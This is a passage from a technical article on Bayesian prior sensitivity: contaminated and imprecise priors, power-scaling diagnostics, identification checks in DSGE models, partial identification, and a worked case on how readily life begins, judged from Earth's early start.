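The posterior mean moves much less, staying between 0.081% and 0.130% over the same set of priors. This much doubt about the prior is therefore acceptable for a rough estimate, but not when someone needs 99% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Contamination has a larger effect when the data are far from the values that were likely under the base prior. Ruggeri gives figures for a standard normal base prior, 10% contamination and a measurement with a standard error of 1. A measurement of 2 gives a posterior mean of 1 under the base prior, and from 0.93 to 1.45 across the whole set of contaminated priors. A measurement of 6 gives a posterior mean of 3 under the base prior, and from 2.61 to 8.48 across the set.

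The upper end, 8.48, is higher than the measurement. It comes from a contamination concentrated well above 6, which nobody would have proposed in advance. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, attribute such extreme bounds to choosing the worst prior after the data are known, when that prior may have made the data extremely improbable. Requiring the contamination to be symmetric around zero with a single peak narrows the range to 2.87–5.87. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, show how to calculate the ranges under restrictions like these.

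Every set of priors involves a similar compromise. In *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, Pericchi (1998) notes that a set built from one family of distributions, such as beta distributions with parameters in some range, is easy to compute with but may be too narrow. Sets defined by quantiles, like the one for the gas pipes, match the way people state their beliefs but include priors with very implausible shapes unless the analyst also restricts the shape.

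### A set whose width shows what the prior still controls

For counts, Walley (1996) proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, a set of priors for which a single formula shows how much the prior still influences the result. With two outcomes, failure and success, the set contains every prior of the form Beta$(st, s(1-t))$, where the prior mean $t$ can be anything between 0 and 1. The analyst fixes $s$, the prior's weight in observations.

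After $r$ failures in $n$ trials, the prior with mean $t$ gives a posterior mean of $(r+st)/(n+s)$. Moving $t$ from 0 to 1 produces the bounds

$$\frac{r}{n+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{r+s}{n+s},\qquad\text{with width}\quad\frac{s}{n+s}$$

Before any data, the width is 1, so the probability of a failure could be anything from 0 to 1. The width falls to a half after $s$ trials. For the device with no failures in 20 trials, $s=2$ gives a range of 0 to 2/22, or 9.1%. The uniform, Jeffreys and log-uniform estimates from the first section all lie within this range.

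This range is for the estimate, which is the probability that the next trial fails. Probabilities about the device's underlying failure rate also vary with the prior. Under the same set of priors, the probability that the rate is below 14% is at least 81%, but the probability that it is below 1% ranges from 2% to 100%.

The model's results also don't depend on how many categories the analyst uses, an arbitrary choice that can change the result from a single prior. Walley's main example is a bag of marbles of unknown colours. If one of six draws is red, a uniform prior gives the next marble a 2/8 probability of being red if the analyst distinguishes only red from other colours, and 2/11 if the analyst lists five colours. The imprecise Dirichlet model with $s=2$ gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8 in both cases.

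The choice of $s$ is still an assumption. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) recommends 1 or 2, partly because $s=1$ is enough for the bounds to cover the usual non-informative priors and standard frequentist results for two outcomes. For the device, $s=1$ would almost halve the upper bound, to 4.8%.

Combining a small $s$ with definite prior expectations can be dangerous. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) consider a system with four redundant components, several of which can fail at once. The analyst expects three components to fail together in 1.5% of failure events. Of the 36 recorded events, 35 involved one component and one involved two. With $s=2$, the estimate for triple failures drops from 1.5% to below 0.1%, which Troffaes and colleagues consider far too fast for 36 events.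 A uniform prior over the four possible numbers of failed components gives 2.5%.

They recommend a range for $s$ and a way to choose it. The upper value is the number of single-component failures the analyst would need to see before halving their upper bound on the probability of multiple failures. The lower value is the number of multiple failures they would need to see before halving their lower bound on the probability of single ones. With values of 10 and 1, the range for triple failures is 0.04% to 0.33%. Using two values also widens the bounds when the observed frequency falls outside the range the analyst expected, so a conflict between prior and data shows up as extra uncertainty.

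### When the set is too wide to learn

A set of priors can be too large to be useful. If it includes every possible prior, one member puts all its probability on the device failing half the time, another puts it all on one failure in a billion uses, and updating changes neither. With every such prior included, the range for the failure rate is 0 to 100% both before and after the test, however many trials the engineers run. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves a general version of this for two updating rules, including the usual one of applying Bayes' rule to each member of the set. It shows that without prior information, neither rule allows any updating, however strong the data are. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

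One response to this inertia is to assume ignorance about less. The imprecise Dirichlet model also starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of the next outcome, but data can narrow that range. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains that the model assumes complete ignorance about the next outcome but not about the underlying chances, because it allows only one family of priors with a fixed $s$. The inertia returns as $s$ grows without limit.

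This compromise works only if the records are perfect. A Beta$(st,s(1-t))$ prior with $t$ close to 1 puts nearly all its probability near a failure rate of 100%. A single recorded success rules out a rate of exactly 100%, which is why the model can learn. If there is any chance that someone recorded a failure as a success, a rate of 100% remains possible. Pushing $t$ far enough towards 1 then keeps the estimate near 100%, and the range of estimates is again 0 to 1 whatever the number of trials.

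Another reply is that a sensitivity analysis doesn't need priors that nobody would defend. Pericchi says that each prior in a sensitivity analysis should be a sensible opinion, whereas Walley's approach allows individual priors that are not, because it aims for "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors". An engineer doing a sensitivity analysis can therefore leave out the prior of the person who is certain in advance. Some philosophers extend the idea to the set as a whole and argue that it can be irrational to hold a set that no evidence would change. Critics answer that excluding priors without evidence against them is itself an assumption, and the wide set was meant to avoid assumptions. For practical work, using only sensible priors seems enough, provided the analyst says which priors were left out and why.

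### Power-scaling

Global bounds take effort because someone has to define the set and find its extremes. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) offers a quick local check that requires neither step. The check raises the prior to a power $\alpha$ close to 1, which strengthens the prior if $\alpha$ is above 1 and weakens it if $\alpha$ is below 1. For example, squaring the density of a normal prior divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt2$ and leaves its mean unchanged. The check then does the same to the likelihood, which has roughly the effect of adding or removing observations.

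The calculation starts from an ordinary fitted model, which supplies a few thousand random draws from the posterior.

1. **Reweight the draws.** To scale the prior, the software gives each draw $\theta$ a weight of $p(\theta)^{\alpha-1}$, where $p$ is the prior density. To scale the likelihood, it uses $p(y\mid\theta)^{\alpha-1}$, where $y$ is the data. These "importance weights" turn the old draws into an approximation of the new posterior, so there is no need to fit the model again. The software smooths the largest weights and gives a warning if a few draws dominate.

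2. **Measure the distance.** It compares the cumulative distributions before and after reweighting, $P$ and $Q$, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\frac{\int\left[P\log_2\frac{2P}{P+Q}+Q\log_2\frac{2Q}{P+Q}\right]d\theta}{\int (P+Q)\,d\theta}}$$

This can change if the parameter's sign is reversed, so the software computes both versions and keeps the larger.

3. **Convert it to a rate.** It calculates the distance for $\alpha=1.01$ and $\alpha=1/1.01$, averages the two, and divides by $\log_2 1.01$. The result is the sensitivity, expressed per doubling of $\alpha$.

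4. **Compare it with 0.05.** Kallioinen and colleagues treat a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, they say, this corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations when $\alpha$ doubles. They let users change the threshold to suit the problem.

The two sensitivities together suggest a diagnosis:

| Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Likely cause |
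|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Above 0.05 | The data dominate |
| Above 0.05 | Below 0.05 | The likelihood is weak compared with the prior |
| Above 0.05 | Above 0.05 | The prior and the data conflict |

The event expected once in a thousand trials has a weak likelihood. After 100 trials without the event, the posterior mean was 1/1100. Squaring the Beta(1, 999) prior gives Beta(1, 1997), and the posterior mean falls 48% to 1/2098. Squaring the likelihood is equivalent to having 200 trials without the event, and the mean falls only 8% to 1/1200. By the formula above, the sensitivities are about 0.38 for the prior and 0.04 for the likelihood, which puts the example in the second row.

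A likelihood can be weak even when the sample is not small. Kallioinen and colleagues used six measurements of 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit banknotes to predict which were fake. The measurements separated the two groups perfectly, so a steeper curve always fit better, and the data could not show how steeply the probability of forgery rises with each measurement. Most of the six coefficients had weak likelihoods. All six were sensitive to the prior, and changing it would not remove that sensitivity.

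Their example of conflict is a model that predicts body fat from 13 simple measurements, such as height and wrist size. They gave every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimates looked reasonable. But the wrist coefficient had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09, while no other coefficient's prior sensitivity exceeded 0.03. Strengthening the prior moved the wrist coefficient towards zero, and strengthening the likelihood moved it away.

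The wrist coefficient was sensitive to the prior because wrist circumference (variance 0.83) varies far less than abdomen circumference (variance 102.65). A small difference in wrist size therefore needs a large coefficient to affect the prediction, so a prior that was loose for the abdomen was tight for the wrist. When Kallioinen and colleagues scaled each prior to the spread of its measurement, the wrist coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity fell to 0.00.

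They changed the prior because it was informative by accident. They note that changing it might have been wrong if it had expressed real knowledge about wrists. According to the documentation for priorsense, their software package, its messages likewise give information about how the prior and likelihood interact and do not necessarily indicate a problem.

### What power-scaling misses

Power-scaling strengthens or weakens a prior but cannot directly move its centre. If two experts disagree about where a quantity lies, the analyst still has to run the analysis with a prior based on each opinion.

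Raising the prior to a power also has no effect on a flat prior, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant. For the device with 20 successes and a uniform prior, the prior sensitivity is exactly zero and the likelihood sensitivity is about 0.38. This pattern normally means the data dominate, but here the prior drives the conclusion about whether the failure rate is below 1%. Anyone who uses flat priors by default will therefore get no warning from this check in some of the cases where they most need one.

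A prior that agrees with the data can also go undetected. In the adjusted body-fat model, the data supply nearly all the information about each coefficient, yet the likelihood sensitivities are only 0.08 to 0.10. When the prior and likelihood are normal curves with the same centre, the sensitivity to each is proportional to its share of the precision. A prior that supplied half the information about such a coefficient would therefore have a sensitivity of 0.04 to 0.05, at or just below the threshold.

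Small changes to the prior may not show what a large change would do. Kallioinen and colleagues fitted a model of a treatment for ear infections in 50 children and deliberately used an unreasonable prior for how much the children differ. Power-scaling flagged that parameter but none of the treatment effects, even though these differed from the effects under more reasonable priors. Some older local measures instead overstate the prior's influence. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local sensitivity diagnostics for Bayesian inference*, showed that several of them grow without limit as data accumulate unless the analyst restricts the set of priors.

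Trying a few full alternative priors does not help if they are too alike. For the gas pipes, the analysts compared gamma and log-normal priors with the same means and variances. One class, the wide, deep pipes under the street, had only three failures on 2.8 km, but this gave it the highest raw rate, 0.178. The two priors gave estimates of 0.094 and 0.092. Both contained the same expert opinion that such pipes rarely fail, so their agreement does not show that the result is robust. A hierarchical model, which used data from the other classes in place of the experts' comparisons, gave 0.142.

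Kallioinen and colleagues warn twice against adjusting priors until the diagnostic messages disappear. Making a prior wider or flat will usually remove the messages, even if nobody believes the new prior. It is better to check what the prior was meant to express and correct it only if it expressed something else.

### Testing many priors without refitting

Fitting a complex model can take hours, which discourages people from trying more than one or two priors. Several recent methods reduce the cost. Sugasawa (2024), in *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit*, handles full alternatives as well as slightly stronger or weaker versions of the same prior. For each draw from the original posterior, the analyst computes the ratio $w$ of the new prior density to the old one. The average of $w\theta$ divided by the average of $w$ is the new posterior mean. The same ratios give the Hellinger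 distance $H$ between the two posteriors, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap:

$$H^2=1-\frac{\text{average of }\sqrt{w}}{\sqrt{\text{average of }w}}$$

Reweighting works only if the original draws cover the region that the new prior favours, so Sugasawa advises starting from the more spread-out prior. For the device, about 45% of the posterior probability lies below a failure rate of one in ten thousand under the log-uniform prior with a lower bound of one in a million, compared with only 0.2% under the uniform prior. If the 4,000 original draws were made with the uniform prior, about eight of them would have to represent nearly half of the new posterior. "More spread out" has to mean on a logarithmic scale here, because the uniform prior looks wider on the ordinary scale.

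*Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* (2026) guards against this by fitting a curve to the largest weights and calculating a number, $\hat k$, that measures how much a few draws dominate. When $\hat k$ exceeds 0.7, the analyst should fit the model again. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a software package, avoids reweighting by training a neural network on simulated data from many versions of a model, with the width of the prior as one of the inputs. The user can then change the width and get a new posterior without retraining.

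Quick recalculation with different priors is especially valuable for Bayes factors, which can depend heavily on the prior even when the estimate does not. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the data. Suppose a measured effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero. One hypothesis says the true effect is zero, and the other gives it a normal prior centred on zero. If that prior's standard deviation is one standard error, the Bayes factor is 3.4 in favour of an effect. If it is 100 standard errors, the factor is 4.4 in favour of zero, because the wide prior puts most of its probability on effects much larger than the one measured. Widening the prior from 10 to 100 standard errors changes the estimated effect by only 1% but changes the Bayes factor almost tenfold.

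*Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) recovers the Bayes factor for a whole range of prior settings from one additional fit. In this example, plotting the Bayes factor across prior widths would show the conclusion switching at about 23 standard errors. The tails of the prior also matter. *From priors to performance* (2026), which uses external data to build priors, compared a normal prior with a Cauchy one and found that the most complete model had a higher posterior probability under the Cauchy prior. That model also had a higher probability under the Cauchy prior before the data were included, so the difference between the two results did not come from the data alone.

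## Measuring how fast the estimate updates as data accumulate

The checks so far use only the data already collected, so they don't show what more data would do. More data of the same kind would eventually make the prior irrelevant for some quantities but never for others. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value exactly. To find out whether a quantity is identified, an analyst can measure how the posterior precision (one over the variance) grows with the number of observations.

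### One reading, two unknowns

Suppose an instrument has an unknown constant bias, so each reading is the sum of the true value, the bias, and random noise with variance 1. The analyst gives the true value and the bias independent normal priors, each with mean 0 and variance 1. After $n$ readings, the posterior variance of the true value is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$.

| Readings | Variance of the true value | Its precision | Precision ÷ readings | Precision of the sum | Precision ÷ readings |
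|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.5 | – |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 0.19 | 10.5 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 100.5 | 1.005 |

The variance of the true value falls quickly at first and then stops at 0.5, while the precision of the sum rises by one with every reading. To see why, write the true value $\theta$ and the bias $b$ in terms of their sum and difference:

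$$\theta=\tfrac12\,(\theta+b)+\tfrac12\,(\theta-b)$$

The readings measure only the sum, so the difference keeps its prior variance of 2. This contributes $2/4=0.5$ to the variance of $\theta$ however many readings there are. After one reading, the true value and the sum both have a precision of exactly 1.5, so these precisions don't show that the estimate of the true value has almost stopped improving.

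If the readings average 4, the estimate of the true value approaches 2, because equal priors split the sum equally. An analyst who gave the true value a prior variance of 9 would end up near 3.6, and no number of further readings would show which estimate is right.

*Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) defines a parameter as not identified when two different values give every possible dataset the same probability. Here, a true value of 3 with a bias of 1 predicts the same readings as a true value of 1 with a bias of 3.

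Not all Bayesians use "identified" this way. Gelman, in *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014), says that in the broadest sense a model is identified if its posterior is a proper distribution. The instrument's model meets that definition because its priors were proper. The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", and the posterior does exist and follow correctly from the assumptions. But a reader who sees that the variance has halved may wrongly assume that further readings would halve it again.

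Having too little data is a different problem. *Identifiability analysis using data cloning* distinguishes identifiability, which is whether any possible data could determine a quantity, from estimability, which is whether the data at hand can. The failure rate of the device that passed 20 trials is identifiable because enough trials would reveal it, but 20 were too few to estimate it.

### Two indicators

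The problem is easy to see with two unknowns and one sum. It is much harder to spot in macroeconomists' dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the behaviour of a whole economy from the decisions of households and firms, because the models' parameters affect the data through complicated non-linear formulas. Economists commonly judged whether a parameter was identified by comparing its posterior with its prior. That comparison can mislead, so Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2013) proposed two indicators in *On identification of Bayesian DSGE models*.

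The conditional-prior comparison builds on work by the econometrician Dale Poirier. In 1998 he showed that an unidentified parameter keeps its prior unchanged only under two conditions. Its prior must be independent of the identified parameters, and its allowed range must not depend on them. If either condition fails, learning about the identified parameters spills over. The posterior of an unidentified parameter $\theta_1$ is then its prior conditional on the identified parameters $\theta_2$, averaged over what the data have shown about them:

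$$p(\theta_1\mid \text{data})=\int p(\theta_1\mid\theta_2)\,p(\theta_2\mid \text{data})\,d\theta_2$$

If an analyst computes both sides and they match, everything the posterior shows about $\theta_1$ came through the prior's link between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. For the instrument, the prior for the true value given the sum has mean half the sum and variance 0.5. After 10 readings the sum has variance $1/10.5$, so the right-hand side has variance $0.5+0.25/10.5=0.524$, which equals the posterior variance in the table.

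This works only if $\theta_2$ is identified. If the analyst used the bias instead, the variance on the right-hand side would be 1, because the two priors are independent. The mismatch with 0.524 would wrongly suggest that the readings identify the true value. In a DSGE model, the analyst often does not know which parameters are identified.

The update-rate check avoids that requirement. In a large sample, the posterior precision matrix is approximately $nJ+H$, where $J$ is the information in one observation and $H$ is the prior precision. For a single parameter, precision divided by sample size then approaches

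$$J_{11}-J_{12}\,J_{22}^{-1}\,J_{21}$$

$J_{11}$ is the information each observation would supply if all the other parameters were known. The subtracted part is the information lost because changes in the other parameters could have had the same effect. For an identified parameter the difference is positive, and precision grows in proportion to $n$. For the instrument, every entry of $J$ is 1, so the difference is $1-1=0$.

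Real records are rarely long enough to show the pattern, so Koop and colleagues, in the 2011 working-paper version, use simulated ones:

1. Choose values for the parameters, such as the prior means, and simulate a long dataset from the model, for example 10,000 periods.
2. Estimate the model on the first 10 periods, then the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000.
3. For each parameter, divide the posterior precision by the number of periods.
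4. Repeat with other parameter values, because the result holds only near the values used in the simulation.

If the ratio of precision to sample size settles at a positive number, this indicates that the parameter is identified. If the ratio keeps falling towards zero, the parameter is unidentified or only weakly identified. When it falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in data, precision has stopped growing.

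### Trials on artificial economies

Koop and colleagues first tried both indicators on a model where they knew the data contain no information about one parameter, the discount factor. The model has three equations, for the interest rate, output and inflation, and the discount factor multiplies expected future inflation. Because the model's shocks are unpredictable, expected future inflation never departs from its normal level, so the discount factor has no effect on the data.

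Although the data don't identify the discount factor, its variance fell from 1 in the prior to 0.516 after 10 periods. The model allows only parameter combinations that give a single stable solution, and this restriction ties the discount factor to parameters that the data do identify. With a prior covariance of 0.9 between the discount factor and one such parameter, the variance fell to 0.128 after 10,000 periods. Most of that fall follows from the prior alone, since knowing the other parameter exactly would reduce the variance to $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

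Both indicators correctly showed that the discount factor was not identified. With 100 periods of data, its posterior coincided with the averaged conditional prior. As the number of periods rose from 100 to 10,000, its variance under independent priors fell only from 0.432 to 0.411, while the variance of the identified parameter fell from 0.005 to 0.00003.

A harder test used an equation in which inflation depends on current output and expected inflation. If output depends only on its previous value, the data determine only one combination of the effect of output, $\gamma$, and the weight on expected inflation, $\beta$, so neither parameter is identified. The variance of $\gamma$ still fell from 0.1 in the prior to 0.009 after 10,000 periods, because $\beta$ must lie between 0 and 1, which confines $\gamma$ to a limited range once the combination is known. This contraction of 0.91 could be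 mistaken for strong evidence from the data. Between 100 and 10,000 periods, however, the variance of $\gamma$ fell only about fivefold, while that of an identified parameter would fall about a hundredfold.

If output also depends on its value two periods earlier, both parameters become identified, but how well they are identified depends on the strength of that second effect. The table gives the posterior variance of $\beta$, whose uniform prior has a variance of 0.083.

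| Effect of output two periods earlier | 10 periods | 100 periods | 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| 0.01 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.070 |
| 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.036 |
| 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |

In the second row, $\beta$ is identified in theory, but 10,000 periods of data (2,500 years if the data are quarterly) have hardly changed its variance, so for practical purposes it might as well be unidentified.

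### A model of the US economy

Chadha and Shibayama (2018), in *Bayesian Estimation of DSGE models*, applied the update-rate check to one of the best-known DSGE models, published by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters in 2007. Smets and Wouters, when they introduced the model, cited the lower variance of the posteriors as a sign that the data were informative about behaviour.

Chadha and Shibayama simulated 10,000 periods of the model's seven economic series and estimated it on progressively longer stretches. They summarised the results in an identification ratio, which compares a sample of $n$ periods with one of $N$:

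$$\frac{n\times\text{posterior variance after }n}{N\times\text{posterior variance after }N}$$

The ratio is 1 if precision grows in proportion to the data. If precision does not grow at all, the ratio is $n/N$, which is 0.1 when comparing 1,000 periods with 10,000.

Only two of the 41 parameters were clearly unidentified. One describes how customers' sensitivity to prices changes with demand, and the other describes how employers' sensitivity to wages does. Each appears in the equations only together with another parameter, the probability that a firm cannot reset its price or that a worker cannot reset a wage. Many combinations of values for each pair therefore fit equally well, as with the true value and the bias. Smets and Wouters had fixed both unidentified parameters at 10 instead of estimating them.

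Other parameters were identified to very different degrees. The ratio comparing 1,000 periods with 10,000 was 0.38 for the long-run inflation rate and 0.64 for the strength of the central bank's response to inflation. For trend growth it was 130, far above the theoretical value of 1. Parameters describing the outside shocks were generally better identified than those describing policy or price-setting, which is a drawback when the model is used to judge monetary policy.

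The theoretical threshold of 1 proved too strict. The median ratio was 0.31 when comparing 10 periods with 100, and 0.97 when comparing 5,000 with 10,000. To see how a prior produces this, suppose an identified parameter has a prior worth 100 observations. The ratio is 0.18 for 10 against 100 observations, because the prior supplies most of the precision in the smaller sample, and 0.92 for 1,000 against 10,000. Chadha and Shibayama therefore recommend large samples and use 0.8 as the dividing line between weakly and well-identified parameters, though they expect the right figure to vary between models.

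The check also has practical problems. The software has to find the peak of the posterior, and if a parameter is completely unidentified there may be no distinct peak. The analyst then has to know which parameters to leave out before running the check that would reveal them. In some runs the search failed for no obvious reason and had to start from a slightly different part of the simulated data. Two simulations with different random numbers gave ratios with a correlation of only 0.68, although the two unidentified parameters stood out both times. Computing the variances from the curvature at the peak gave nearly the same results as drawing thousands of samples from the posterior, and took far less time.

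### Copying the real data

Data cloning, which the statistician Subhash Lele and colleagues introduced in 2007 for ecological models, needs no simulated data. The analyst makes $K$ copies of the real dataset and estimates the model as if the copies were independent. This raises the likelihood to the power $K$, an extreme version of the likelihood half of power-scaling. As $K$ grows, the prior's influence on an identified parameter disappears, and the posterior narrows around the value that fits the data best, with its variance falling in proportion to $1/K$. If the variance stops falling, the likelihood is flat. *Estimability and Likelihood Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models Using Data Cloning* describes the method as a simple graphical test. Copying a single instrument reading 100 times gives the same 0.502 as taking 100 readings.

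The cloned posterior understates the real uncertainty because copies add no new evidence. For example, 500 copies of the 20 successful trials would be counted as 10,000 trials without a failure, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03%.

Chaim and Laurini (2022), in *Data Cloning Estimation and Identification of a Medium-Scale DSGE Model*, applied data cloning to the Smets–Wouters model, using up to 25 copies of 230 quarters of US data. For an identified parameter, 25 copies should reduce the posterior standard deviation to about a fifth of its original value. For the parameter governing how intensively firms use their capital, the standard deviation rose from 0.21 to 0.39. Extra copies cannot increase the variance in a Gaussian model, so the rise may partly reflect sampling problems as well as a flat likelihood.

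Like Chadha and Shibayama, they find that the shock parameters do better overall, but the two studies disagree about other parameters. Trend growth had the highest ratio in the simulations but was only weakly identified with cloning, while the discount factor did fairly well with cloning and poorly in the simulations. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the precision of a trend estimate can grow faster than in proportion to the length of the series, and copies of a short series cannot reproduce that.

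Cloning also showed where the prior had been constraining an estimate. Smets and Wouters estimated the persistence of shocks to firms' price markups at 0.89, where 1 would mean that the shocks never fade. As the number of copies of the data grew, the estimate rose to 0.99, which implies that the shocks fade much more slowly.

### A good rate with a short record

A simulation can show that a parameter is identified in a model without showing that the model is right. Suppose the analyst forgot the instrument's bias and modeled each reading as the true value plus noise. The simulated readings would then have no bias. Precision would grow by one with each reading, the ratio would settle at 1, and the analyst would conclude that the true value was identified. But the average of the real readings would converge on the true value plus the bias. Cloning would not reveal the mistake, because the analyst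 would be fitting the same wrong model to every copy.

The actual sample may also be too small even when the estimate updates at a good rate. With a uniform prior, the device's posterior precision divided by the number of trials rises from 27 after 20 successes to 206 after 200. The failure rate therefore looks very well identified, but this doesn't show that the 20 trials the engineers actually ran are enough to tell whether it is below 1%. The same applies to the third row of the table for $\beta$, where the variance falls as the periods accumulate but is still 71% of the prior variance after 100 of them. Including the real sample size among the simulated ones helps the analyst see how much of the prior would remain in a record of that length.

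### When the data give only a range

A quantity is set-identified when unlimited data would narrow it to a range but not to a single value. The prior determines how belief is spread within that range.

Suppose a company sells a device to 1,000 customers and 800 report back, 40 of them with a failure. If none of the 200 who didn't reply had a failure, the overall failure rate is 4%, and if all of them did, it is 24%. With a million customers and the same reply rate, the company would know both ends of this range more precisely, but the range would still be 20 percentage points wide.

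An analyst who gives the silent customers' failure rate a uniform prior will estimate an overall rate of about 14%, while one who expects them to resemble the customers who replied will estimate 5%. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the general result, in which the data determine the region of possible values and the prior alone determines belief within it. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that a policy rule based on a single prior of this kind depends on that prior even with unlimited data.

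*Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* (Baumeister and Hamilton, 2015) examines a method economists use to separate the causes of movements in several series. Economists using it often assume only the direction of each effect, for example that buyers want less at higher prices and sellers offer more. The paper shows that if unexplained movements in price and quantity are positively correlated, every downward slope for demand is compatible with the data. Any conclusion about how strongly buyers respond to price then depends entirely on the prior, even with an infinite sample. Baumeister and Hamilton recommend stating the prior openly and defending it with outside evidence.

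*Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) divides the prior into a part that data can revise and a part that they cannot. In the example, the revisable part concerns the failure rate among customers who reply, and the unrevisable part concerns the rate among those who do not. The analyst keeps a single prior for the revisable part but, instead of choosing one for the unrevisable part, uses every prior that the assumptions allow. With a uniform prior for the customers who reply, the estimates of the overall failure rate range from 4.1% to 24.1%. The analyst also reports a robust interval, which is the shortest interval that has at least, say, 95% probability under every prior in the set.

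Comparing the widths of the intervals gives a measure of how informative the unrevisable part of a single prior is:

$$1-\frac{\text{width of the interval under that prior}}{\text{width of the robust interval}}$$

With very many customers, the robust interval is the whole range from 4% to 24%. Under the uniform prior, the 95% interval runs from 4.5% to 23.5%, so the measure is 0.05. A Beta(1, 19) prior, which expects a 5% failure rate among the silent customers, gives an interval from 4.0% to 7.5% and a measure of 0.82. Under this prior, four-fifths of the apparent precision comes from an assumption that these data cannot test. The uniform prior's low score doesn't show that it is neutral, because the measure compares only interval widths and the uniform prior still set the estimate at 14%.

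Sometimes the range is so narrow that the prior hardly matters. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) compares standard and robust 68% intervals for the effects of an oil supply shock and finds them similar. By contrast, earlier robust analyses of other questions had found that much of the apparent information came from the prior.

An analysis can also estimate the range itself. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) does this, and proves that under suitable conditions the posterior for the range converges to the true range as data accumulate. To detect a wrong model, it also uses the posterior probability that the range is empty, meaning that no parameter value fits both the data and the assumptions. With a range of 4% to 24%, the company would at least know what to do next. Reaching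 100 of the 200 silent customers would halve the range's width, but no number of further sales with the same reply rate could do so.

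## A worked case: how readily life begins, judged from one planet

Some of the oldest rocks on Earth contain signs of life, so life probably began within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable. Many scientists have taken this early start as evidence that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, happens easily wherever conditions resemble those of the young Earth. But the argument rests on one planet, and no one could have asked the question if that planet had no life. The astrophysicist Charley Lineweaver told Physics World that the early start is probably the best evidence there is and "deserves to be squeezed as much as possible". Researchers have analyzed it for more than twenty years, and much of their disagreement comes from the prior.

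### A lower limit of 13%

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common…?*, compared the problem to a lottery. Someone picks a gambler at random from all those who won within the first $N$ days, and this gambler turns out to have won on the first day. The early win suggests that winning is easy, even though everyone in the group had to be a winner. For the Earth, a "day" is the longest time that life could have taken to appear, which they put at about 600 million years. If $q$ is the chance that life starts on an Earth-like planet in one such period, the probability of a first-day win is

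$$\frac{q}{1-(1-q)^N}$$

They set $N=2$, which assumes that life could have taken twice as long to begin and still left time for people to evolve. They concluded with 95% confidence that life starts within two periods on more than 13% of Earth-like planets.

With $N=2$ the formula simplifies to $1/(2-q)$, which rises from 0.5 near $q=0$ to 1 at $q=1$. The data therefore never favour one value of $q$ over another by more than two to one, far too little to exclude low values. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, traced the 13% to the uniform prior on $q$.

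Removing the data shows how much that prior contributed. The uniform prior alone gives a 95% probability that $q$ is above 5%. Life would then start within two periods on more than $1-0.95^2$, or about 10%, of planets. The early start of life on Earth raises this lower limit to 13%. Changing the prior has a much larger effect. With a log-uniform prior on $q$ from one in a million to 1, the same data give a lower limit of about 4 in a million of planets, and if the prior starts at one in a billion, the limit is about 6 in a billion.

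Brewer objects that a uniform prior gives almost no weight to values of $q$ such as one in a million. He instead uses a log-uniform prior for the average waiting time for life. The posterior then peaks near the time life took to appear, but for longer waits it levels off rather than falling to zero. Unless other evidence sets a maximum waiting time, the area under the curve is infinite, so there is no 95% interval.

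### A likelihood that is flat at both ends

Spiegel and Turner (2012), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, modeled abiogenesis as a Poisson process, in which life starts at a constant average rate $\lambda$ once a planet is habitable. The probability that it has started by time $t$ is then $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. The real chemistry must have involved many steps, but they judged too little was known to justify a more detailed model.

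They then allowed for a selection effect. Evolution took nearly four billion years to produce people. If it always takes that long, anyone who can ask about the origin of life on a planet of the Earth's age will find that it happened early, whether $\lambda$ is high or low. So the relevant probability is that life starts within the time it took here, $\Delta t_1$, given that it starts within the longest time that would still have left room for observers, $\Delta t_2$:

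$$P(\text{data}\mid\lambda)=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t_1}}{1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t_2}}$$

This is the lottery formula in continuous time, with $\Delta t_2/\Delta t_1$ in place of $N$.

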